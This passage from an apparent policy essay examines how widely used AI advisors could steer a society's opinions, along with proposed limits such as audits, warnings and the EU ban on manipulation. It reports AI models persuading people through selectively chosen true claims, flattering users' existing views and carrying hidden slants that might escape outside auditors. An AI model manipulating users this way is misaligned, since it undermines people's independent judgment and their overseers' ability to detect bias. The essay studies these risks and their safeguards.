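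Researchers could also keep the recommendation the same and vary the quality of the argument, as Landes and colleagues did, but use plausible errors instead of nonsense. For example, an argument for a larger population might use "better" to mean better for each person in one step and better in total in the next. Philosophers who disagree about population ethics can usually agree that such an argument is invalid, so researchers can judge its validity without an agreed answer to the moral question. If people change their views as much after reading the invalid argument as after reading a valid one, they are not following the reasoning.

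Researchers can also test what people know about the facts relevant to a moral question, such as what happened in countries that legalised euthanasia. After talking to an informative advisor, people should know more of the facts that favour each side. If they have learned only the facts that favour the advisor's recommendation, the advisor has presented the facts selectively, even if every answer they give is correct.

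Finally, researchers could tell people which side the advisor had instructions to take, show them what it omitted, and ask for their view again. This follows Jones and Bergen's idea that rationally persuaded people can stand by their new view. A large reversal would be good evidence that the advisor had steered them. Little or no reversal would be harder to interpret, because people may defend choices they have already made, as the shoppers who kept their sponsored books perhaps did.

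## When a whole society consults the same few advisors

Experiments so far have measured how people respond to their own conversations. A million conversations with one model can affect a society very differently from a million conversations with separate human advisors, even if the model is no more persuasive than any of them.

### How leans add up

Suppose every advisor, human or machine, has a lean on some question that moves the people it talks to a few points up or down a 100-point scale from where the merits alone would put them. Leans average zero across all possible advisors, and their typical size (the standard deviation) is 5 points.

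Suppose an advisor's lean typically shifts its users' opinions by 5 points. If a million people each consult a different advisor, and the leans are independent, they nearly cancel out, and the average opinion typically shifts by 5/√1,000,000 = 0.005 points. If everyone consults the same advisor, the average shifts by the full 5 points. With four independent providers that each serve a quarter of the public, the typical shift is 5/√4 = 2.5 points.

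Individual conversations are equally biased in all three cases, but people with separate advisors will soon meet others whose advisors pushed them the opposite way.

The calculation assumes that the lean moves everyone equally and that providers have equal shares of the public. If one provider had 70 percent of users and three others had 10 percent each, the typical shift would be 3.6 points instead of 2.5. It also assumes that providers' leans are independent, which is doubtful when they train their models on much the same text. If every pair of leans has a correlation of *ρ*, the typical shift with *k* equal providers is

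5 × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*).

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro also cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. The table uses these figures as a rough guide to how far advisors might share leans.

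| Whom people consult | Correlation between leans | Typical shift in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A million separate advisors | 0 | 0.005 |
| A million separate advisors | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Four providers | 0 | 2.5 |
| Four providers | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| One provider | – | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.77, even a hundred providers would reduce the shift only to 4.4 points. But human advisors' influences also cancel out far less than in the ideal case, because the advisors grow up in the same culture and read the same news. On these figures, four AI providers would shift average opinion roughly two to three times as far as a million human advisors, rather than hundreds of times as far.

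The true gap may be smaller still. If two forecasters each give a 30 percent chance to something that then happens, they make the same error even if neither is biased. The correlation of 0.77 therefore probably overstates how similar the models' biases are.

Shared errors also make agreement between advisors weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose three advisors are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent and all three agree, they are right 98.5 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 80 percent of the time when they agree, no more often than a single advisor. A user sees three matching answers in either case. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups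 often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

Independent advisors often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if a user consults 20 of them, each 90 percent accurate, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent 61 percent of the time. A society with independent advisors would therefore look more divided than one whose advisors shared their mistakes, and people might wrongly take the division as a sign of failure.

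### What repetition adds

People who return to the same advisor encounter the same slant each time. If each session shifts a person's view by *d*, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift remains at the next session, the total shift approaches *d*/(1 − *r*).

If each monthly session adds 5 points and a third of the shift survives each month (the share Vargiu and Nai give for the American voter study), the total would approach 7.5 points. With the 40 percent from the 2025 British experiments, it would approach 8.3. Keeping 40 percent for a month is equivalent to keeping about 80 percent each week, so weekly sessions would take the total towards 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 points.

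These totals are probably too high, because later sessions would persuade less than the first, and Kalla's field experiment showed no clear build-up.

The formula can also underestimate the effect, because it assumes that opinions slip back at a constant rate, whereas the fading seems to slow over time. If retention follows a smooth curve from 39 percent at one month to 14 percent at ten, twelve monthly sessions would add up to about 16 points, twice what the formula gives. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations compound at all.

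Repetition magnifies a human advisor's lean by the same factor, but few people consult a human advisor every week. The speed of the change could matter too. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside observed that movements normally take time to spread because they have to persuade some people who then persuade others. A system that talks directly to millions could skip those steps, and they doubted that political institutions were prepared for the shock.

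### Do today's models lean the same way?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closest to a test with ordinary advisors. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six models, which came from different companies and were not told to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbot design. The rest, the control group, talked about travel.

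The six models shifted participants' opinions in similar ways. The researchers found a difference between models on only one of the twelve topics, and with that many topics tested, it could easily have been chance. Participants did rate the models differently for accuracy and enjoyment, so products that feel quite different to use may still have similar effects on users' opinions. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

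Models might also move people in the same direction because one side has better arguments. Hewitt and colleagues checked this against deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses them in small groups and questions experts. The models tended to move opinion in the same direction as earlier polls on the same 65 proposals, while chats about travel did not. This is some of the most encouraging evidence about AI advisors, but it doesn't rule out a shared lean. The match was far from perfect, and a model could favor the side with better arguments on most questions and still be slanted on a few.

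After the polls on political issues, participants' opinions were less spread out and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. After the chats, opinions were slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the control group, and the partisan gap had not changed. The researchers suggest that models' responses may be more flattering to users' existing views than a fellow citizen's would be.

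### Does AI narrow the range of views?

Advisors that share a lean can shift people's opinions without making them more alike. If an advisor moves everyone 5 points in the same direction, the spread of opinion stays the same, so someone who watched only for polarization or conformity would miss the shift.

Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes two early experiments. In the 2023 experiment, people who used a model trained on human feedback wrote essays with more similar content. In the 2024 one, each ChatGPT user came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT had suggested similar ones to different people.

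Newer models have a similar effect on how people present their opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political proposals, then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. The writers changed the AI's text only 23 percent of the time, and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. Readers who did not know which was which rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike on 22 of 29 measures, such as how confident or angry the writer seemed. They also rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the paragraphs were AI-assisted.

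Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed these impressions in the same direction. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, yet warning them that AI tends to have this effect did not make them edit more or choose the AI's version less often. In a period of reflection, people who read one another's AI-assisted contributions would get a distorted picture of what their fellow citizens think, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

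Other results point the other way. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found this effect even when participants knew that the bot was an AI, although the bot did not make participation more balanced. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The community's forecasts did not become less varied, and he found no clear sign that the models had skewed them. But the study had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

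Opinions might diverge over the long run. Forethought expects that people may choose superintelligent advisors with different training and personalities, which would lead even similar people to very different conclusions. That depends on suppliers offering substantially different advisors, and the six models in *DeliberationBench* differed little from one another.

An AI advisor's influence may also depend on whom people talk to. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which groups of similar people responded differently to a language model than groups with more varied contacts. It suggests that a model has more influence where people hear fewer other viewpoints, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. If the hypothesis is right, a society whose members talk to each other less because everyone has an advisor would also be easier for that advisor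 to influence.

### AI in group discussions

People would presumably reflect together as well as alone, and researchers have tried using AI to help groups. The best-known early system, the Habermas Machine, appeared in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The software uses those predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

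*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), co-written by some of the developers of an AI mediator, reviews the results of experiments with it. Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave the minority somewhat more than its share. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. It also describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it.

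The system picks the statement it predicts people will endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from a critic named Volpe that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never made agreement the goal of deliberation. A group can sometimes agree on a statement because the statement leaves out what they disagree about most. That may be fine for a council that has to act soon, but a society in a period of reflection has put off its decisions so that it can examine those disagreements.

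Later experiments tested AI facilitators in live discussions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups whose members held different information shared 2.9 more facts with an AI facilitator than with none. Groups with a human facilitator shared only 0.4 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether such help leads to better decisions. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem in which each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. The AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when people seemed to be agreeing too fast, but it did not know the candidates' qualities. Groups without the AI chose correctly 32.6 percent of the time, compared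 with 56.5 percent for groups with it.

Part of that gain may come from agreement rather than insight. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and AI facilitation made groups much more likely to vote unanimously for someone. In one version, the AI messaged each member privately. Those groups were correct just as often as the groups with a shared facilitator, but they did not reveal detectably more private information about the best candidate than groups without AI. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can help people reach a correct answer without knowing the answer or recommending one.

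A facilitator can also influence the outcome without anyone intending it to. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three people divide real donations among three charities at a time. In the larger of their two studies, with 675 people, they compared two styles of AI facilitation with none. Neither style significantly increased agreement, which was already high, but both reduced the share going to the Global Fund for Women, one by 5.5 percentage points and the other by 3.8.

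The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI's summaries often repeated unusual proposals and made them sound more official, which gave the group a number to start from. The researchers had not planned this analysis and looked at nine charities, but an effect this clear is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants preferred having the AI, often because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make their contributions more equal.

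For a single group, a shift of that size is a quirk of the facilitator. But if one company's model facilitated a million groups, the same charity could lose money in nearly all of them. A million human facilitators would have equally odd habits, but different facilitators would favour different charities.

Some AI systems may also join groups as members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape to one another in random pairs for 40 rounds, until they settled on a common description. They varied the share of AI agents in the group.

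| Share of AI agents | Strength of consensus (similarity of final descriptions) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | about 0.53 |
| 50% | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

With a few agents, the group agreed more strongly and settled on human descriptions, because the agents adapted to the people. With many, it agreed almost as strongly but adopted the agents' style, replacing descriptions such as "a sitting rabbit" with lists of triangles and squares. When agents made up a third of the group, they already supplied 61 percent of the words in the final descriptions. The agents' descriptions were similar from the start and changed less than people's did, so people kept encountering the same wording from different partners and gradually adopted it.

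When the researchers used a smaller, less capable model in groups where agents made up a third of the members, consensus recovered to 0.725 and the agents had less influence on its content. A cap on ability might therefore limit this kind of influence, although both models were already well below any proposed cap. People also have little reason to defend one description of a shape over another, and would probably hold on to a moral conviction longer.

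### Do opposed advocates cancel out?

A society could deal with a persuasive advisor by giving the other side one too. Researchers can test whether the two would cancel out, but the main experiments have not done so. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes the voter study, in which each American participant talked to only one candidate's chatbot. The results therefore show how far two advocates can push separate audiences apart, but not where a person ends up after hearing both.

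Some evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, where a corrective conversation more than reversed the effect of a misleading one. But the facts supported the corrective conversation, and it came second.

An experiment with 83 people hints that a balanced chatbot may avoid swaying people when the facts don't settle the question. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 percent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33 percent after one that always agreed and 31 percent after a balanced one. Perhaps roughly a third of people change their answer after any conversation on a topic, in which case the balanced chatbot had almost no effect of its own. This is only a guess, because each group had fewer than 30 people.

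Two opposing advocates cancel out only if they are equally persuasive. If one moves listeners up 10 points and the other moves them down 9, everyone who hears both ends up 1 point higher. If the whole society hears the same pair, that shift does not average out. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. The judge was a model, so people might respond differently. But if the result holds for people and both advocates run on the same model, the side that model favours would have the better advocate in every debate, even with identical instructions.

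Opposed advocates can also overlook the same questions. Even a brilliant, balanced debate between two models trained on the same text could leave the public with too few options. It might cover whether the future should hold ten billion people or a hundred billion, but not whether those people should be biological. Human debaters miss things too, but a large enough crowd of them is likely to include someone who raises the missing question.

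### Influence may pass to the suppliers

Giving poor campaigns the same persuasive AI as rich ones would not remove the problem of unequal influence, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. If both sides of every dispute rely on the same few models, influence would pass from the users to the companies that build the models, because those companies can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

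AI suppliers already decide which positions their models will promote, as GPT-5.2's resistance to promoting conspiracy theories showed. Few people would object to that choice, but a company could use the same power to make its model argue less persuasively for a tax on AI companies. The campaign for the tax might never find out why the model's arguments kept failing.

Competition would limit this power if users noticed a model's slant and could switch to a model without it. If all the main providers' models slant the same way, users have no better model to switch to.

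Hackenburg and colleagues also give the opposing case, that cheap, skilled advocacy could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with well-funded rivals, who can already afford the best human persuaders.

The cost estimates that Simon cited suggest that this help would be modest in an ordinary campaign. At $48 to $75 per voter instead of $100, a group with $10,000 could persuade about 130 to 210 people instead of 100. A rival with $1 million could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 instead of 10,000, which is still a hundred times as many. Lower prices would therefore help the weaker side catch up only if it had lacked skill or staff, rather than the money to reach people. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, also reports that traditional methods are easier to scale up for now.

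A period of reflection would change this calculation, because no campaign would have to pay for people's attention and a small group's best argument could reach everyone who asked about the subject. That could help weak groups far more than cheaper campaigning would. It would also make them depend on the model's supplier, because the public would hear their case only if the model mentioned it.

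## Other limits that could keep advisors from steering

Suppliers decide which positions their models will argue for, and capping the models' general ability doesn't change that. A cap also does little to limit how many claims a model makes, which instructions it follows or which facts it leaves out. Governments and companies could limit each of these directly. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside considered bans, rules for identifying AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be fully effective. Later experiments show more precisely where some of these measures fail.

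### Shorter, slower replies

When a model was held to a debater's pace, it lost its entire lead over the coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation by two-thirds but reduced the persuasive effect by only about 30 percent, apparently because most of the persuasion comes from the first dozen claims. A limit therefore has to remove a lot of information to reduce influence a little. If 81 percent of the claims were accurate, as in the 2025 experiments, a listener would hear about 10 true claims instead of 30, and 2 false ones instead of 7.

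However, people may not take in thirty facts in fifteen minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter, and that long, instant messages may give them less chance to argue back. But five to ten months later, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders had. On this account, the AI's effect should have faded faster, because opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny usually do.

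Nobody has tested how much people remembered. Participants felt they had learned less from the slowed-down models, but false claims had made people feel they had learned something as readily as true ones, so the feeling is a poor measure of understanding. The limit did not make people leave early, since conversations with the slowed-down models averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 without the limit.

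A regulator could apply the limit only when an advisor recommends something, and let the advisor explain at full length. The advisor could then get around the limit by presenting its case as an explanation.

### Who decides what balance is?

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in the Model Spec. In an earlier version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company already instructed models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity was a default that users and developers could override only with an explicit instruction. The company also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

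In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a model may take a side when asked to, but may not guess which side the user would like.

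In a new passage of its Model Spec that applies directly to a period of reflection, OpenAI warns against a model deciding for itself what a user truly wants, or "what future society should choose" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out what a user has overlooked, for instance before they send an angry email, but it must not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagined advisors that simulate how a person's views would develop over millions of years. Under this rule, such an advisor could presumably show its user the result but could not act on it.

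Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The promise about hidden instructions covers only OpenAI's own products, so another company that builds an advisor on the same model can openly instruct it to take a side. The promise also doesn't cover a lean that a model picks up in training, without any instruction. OpenAI admits that training sometimes teaches behaviour that breaks the rules, which it treats as a serious bug, and that its models do not yet fully comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's own tests for compliance.

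Instructions seem to matter a great deal. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that voters who discussed a policy with a steered model moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's ideological position. They detected no persuasive effect when the same models were not steered. Hewitt and colleagues, however, found that ordinary models moved opinion, mostly in the same direction as citizens' deliberations had. Both results could be right, since people can change their minds during a conversation without moving towards the model's ideology.

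Even a company that sincerely wanted balance would have to define balance. Suppose 18 true considerations favour a policy and 4 count against it, and each shifts a listener's odds by a factor of 1.3 in its own direction. Someone who began 50 percent confident in the policy and heard all 22 would end about 98 percent confident.

| Rule for a short reply | Considerations for and against | Listener ends at |
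|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| Space in proportion to the evidence | 8 and 2 | 83% |

Neither rule gets the listener to 98 percent. Equal space hides the imbalance completely, while the proportional rule does better but requires someone to count and weigh the considerations first. Experts can try to do this for a factual question. But on a question such as whether a larger population is better, people disagree about the weighing itself, so whoever does it for the advisor settles part of the question.

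Accuracy is easier to define than balance, but requiring it rules out fewer ways of steering people. In the conspiracy experiments, an accuracy rule made GPT-4o less persuasive, but it still misled people by using true claims selectively.

Companies also publish frameworks for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 two of them moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

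### Giving the advisor a character

A company can't write a rule for every conversation, so an AI system's behavior depends heavily on its general dispositions, which MacAskill calls its character. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), he argues that AI systems will eventually do most of the world's work, including advising heads of state and helping individuals decide how to vote. Choosing their character would then be like choosing the personality of the entire workforce. He expects many people to have no strong view on a question and to be happy for an AI to guide them.

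MacAskill describes a spectrum from an AI that, like a hammer, serves its owner's purposes whether good or harmful, to an AI with goals entirely its own. He wants an AI in between, with "prosocial drives" but no particular moral view to promote. Such an advisor might nudge a user towards what the user would endorse on reflection, or towards something that clearly benefits society and has little downside for the user.

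Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that many people find this creepy. They might accept nudges from an AI whose values they share, but they would not want to use one built by people with very different philosophical commitments, because they would wonder how it was slanting its answers to steer them.

The objection is especially strong during a period of reflection. MacAskill wants the advisor's idea of a good outcome to be broad and uncontroversial, but his case for reflection is that views nearly everyone once shared now look atrocious. An advisor with the uncontroversial values of 1750 would have nudged its users towards some terrible things. Nudging people towards what they would endorse on reflection also requires predicting where their reflection will lead, and the prediction could help bring about that result.

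MacAskill could answer that a prosocial advisor mostly asks questions, such as how a plan would affect other people, and leaves the user to answer them. He could add that no company can avoid choosing how its advisor influences users, because an advisor that never mentions other people's interests influences them too. This seems right, and it makes it important who makes that choice and whether outsiders can see it. In discussing who should build superintelligence, MacAskill argues that an AI would be less likely to be loyal to a single leader if several democracies wrote its constitution together.

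Companies now choose their models' characters separately, and their choices sometimes differ. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI removed its instructions to love humanity and be curious when it cut back its guidance on style, which he thinks was a mistake because these are not matters of style. Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue, and he thinks the gap between the two companies has, if anything, widened. Google DeepMind reportedly had no team dedicated to character when MacAskill gave his interview in February. These differences could make advisors' leans more independent of one another, although the six models Hewitt and colleagues tested had much the same effect on people's opinions.

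### Warnings and labels

A warning tries to make the listener more careful without changing the advisor. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model meant to change their minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

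The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a plausible range of 37 to 59 percent. Trust in AI did not detectably fall. Some participants were also told which side the model would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection, so it is apparently enough for people to know that the model may have a motive.

The size of the reduction depends on how the researchers average across topics. Measured in points, people without a warning moved by about 8 on a 100-point scale and the warning lowered that by about 2, which would make the reduction nearer a quarter than a half. Both averages are imprecise. Each participant also had only one conversation, and people may come to ignore a warning they see every day for years, as they do the terms and conditions on a website.

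A more serious problem is that a warning can make people less receptive to good advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) showed this in the experiment where ChatGPT truthfully corrected economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some of the 2,144 American participants had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's sources, and had seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders.

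This message cut persuasion by 28 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34 to 22 percent. People who received the message wrote more and argued more, which would be welcome if the model had been misleading them. A note that models have biases which companies try to correct reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan message did. During a period of reflection, a faction could therefore weaken an honest advisor's influence on its own members by persuading them that the advisor belonged to the other side.

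Labelling text as AI-written does much less to limit persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages by GPT-4o on little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved readers' views by 9.7 points on average. Readers who were told that an AI had written the text moved only 0.1 points more than readers who saw no label, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less to 2.0 more. The experiment took place in July 2024, when people knew less about AI. Results differ in other early studies. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which readers found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they attributed to a human expert.

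Only Orchinik and Rand's warning clearly worked, perhaps because it describes a possible motive, while a label just identifies the writer. An advisor's users already know they are talking to an AI, so a label would add nothing for them.

### Checking the answers from outside

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Kalla and his co-authors cite this as a crude example of what companies might do more subtly. They argue that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. A general left or right slant would be easier to find than a slant on a single issue, because it would change answers on many topics.

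Besides repeating the same questions every week, an auditor could ask an advisor to argue each side and compare the length, accuracy and number of claims. Either check would take little effort. Suppose an auditor asks an advisor about two possible futures 200 times, and a fair advisor would put each one first half the time. The standard error is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so an advisor that put one future first 60 percent of the time would be nearly three standard errors from an even split. To detect a one-point shift in people's opinions as reliably, researchers would need more than ten thousand participants in each group, if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points and there are no earlier ratings to adjust for.

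The weekly comparison would not detect a lean that was present from the first week. Comparing the two sides could reveal it, but the auditor would need a standard of balance, which is the same difficulty the company faces. Auditors who use fresh accounts would also miss what an advisor tells someone it has advised for three years. Users could donate their conversations, but they would give up some privacy.

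The slant might also come from outside the company. Kalla and his co-authors point to growing worries about efforts to influence the sources that chatbots draw on. An advisor with neutral instructions could still pass on whatever the best-organised faction had planted on the web. No study has yet tested whether auditors can catch a company that is trying to hide a slant. The case for audits therefore rests on the argument that persuasion leaves traces, and on the fact that some users noticed even the sparse remarks about basic income.

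### Several advisors, or opposed ones

A government could cap the share of the public that any one company advises, which is the only limit in this section on how many people an advisor reaches. Or it could require people to hear from a second advisor before they vote on anything irreversible. That would take up people's time, and many of them would choose a second advisor that agreed with the first.

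It would also have to require advisors that are really different from one another. If four providers' leans were as closely correlated as the errors in Spiro's forecasts, adding sixteen more providers would reduce the typical shift in average opinion only from 4.5 points to 4.4. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 instead would reduce it to 3.4. Regulators know how to count companies, but they have less idea how to make companies train on different text or employ people with different assumptions to judge the answers.

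Making advisors argue against each other would help most when one of them leaves out facts, because its opponent has a reason to supply them. But two advisors built on the same model may overlook the same facts, and the approach has not been tested on questions of value.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which Gallegos and colleagues cite for its labelling requirement, also bans some manipulation. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

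The ban would probably cover an advisor that invented evidence to sell its user a ruinous investment, but probably not one that led a society towards a particular view of population ethics by choosing which true considerations to present. A prosecutor would have to show that the selection was manipulative and that the result was harmful, and nobody could establish the harm without knowing which view is right.

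A law could avoid that problem by regulating procedure. It might require companies to publish their advisors' instructions, report every change in training and give auditors access. A court can decide whether a company kept a change secret without settling moral questions such as how many people ought to exist.

### The limits side by side

Some entries in this table are inferences, because researchers have run experiments only on the limits on length and speed, the accuracy instruction, the warnings and the labels.

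| Limit | Effect per conversation | Reach | Shared lean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on general ability | Little; models below the cap already beat champions | None | None | Unclear |
| Shorter, slower replies | About 30% lower | None | Weaker, but still there | Fewer claims, both true and false |
| Rules for balance and accuracy | Could be much lower, if models comply | None | May spread one company's idea of balance | Better, but facts can still be missing |
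| Prosocial character | Untested | None | Larger if companies choose alike | Untested |
| Warnings | About a quarter to a half lower | None | Weaker, but still there | No change, and people may resist accurate advice |
| AI labels | No clear change | None | None | None |
| Outside audits | May deter hidden slants | None | Can reveal new leans more easily than old ones | Can compare claims for each side |
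| Several independent advisors | Little in any one conversation | Divided among suppliers | Smaller, if their leans differ | Users can catch errors that only one makes |
| EU ban on manipulation | Lower only for harmful manipulation | None | None | Covers some deception, but hardly any selective truth |
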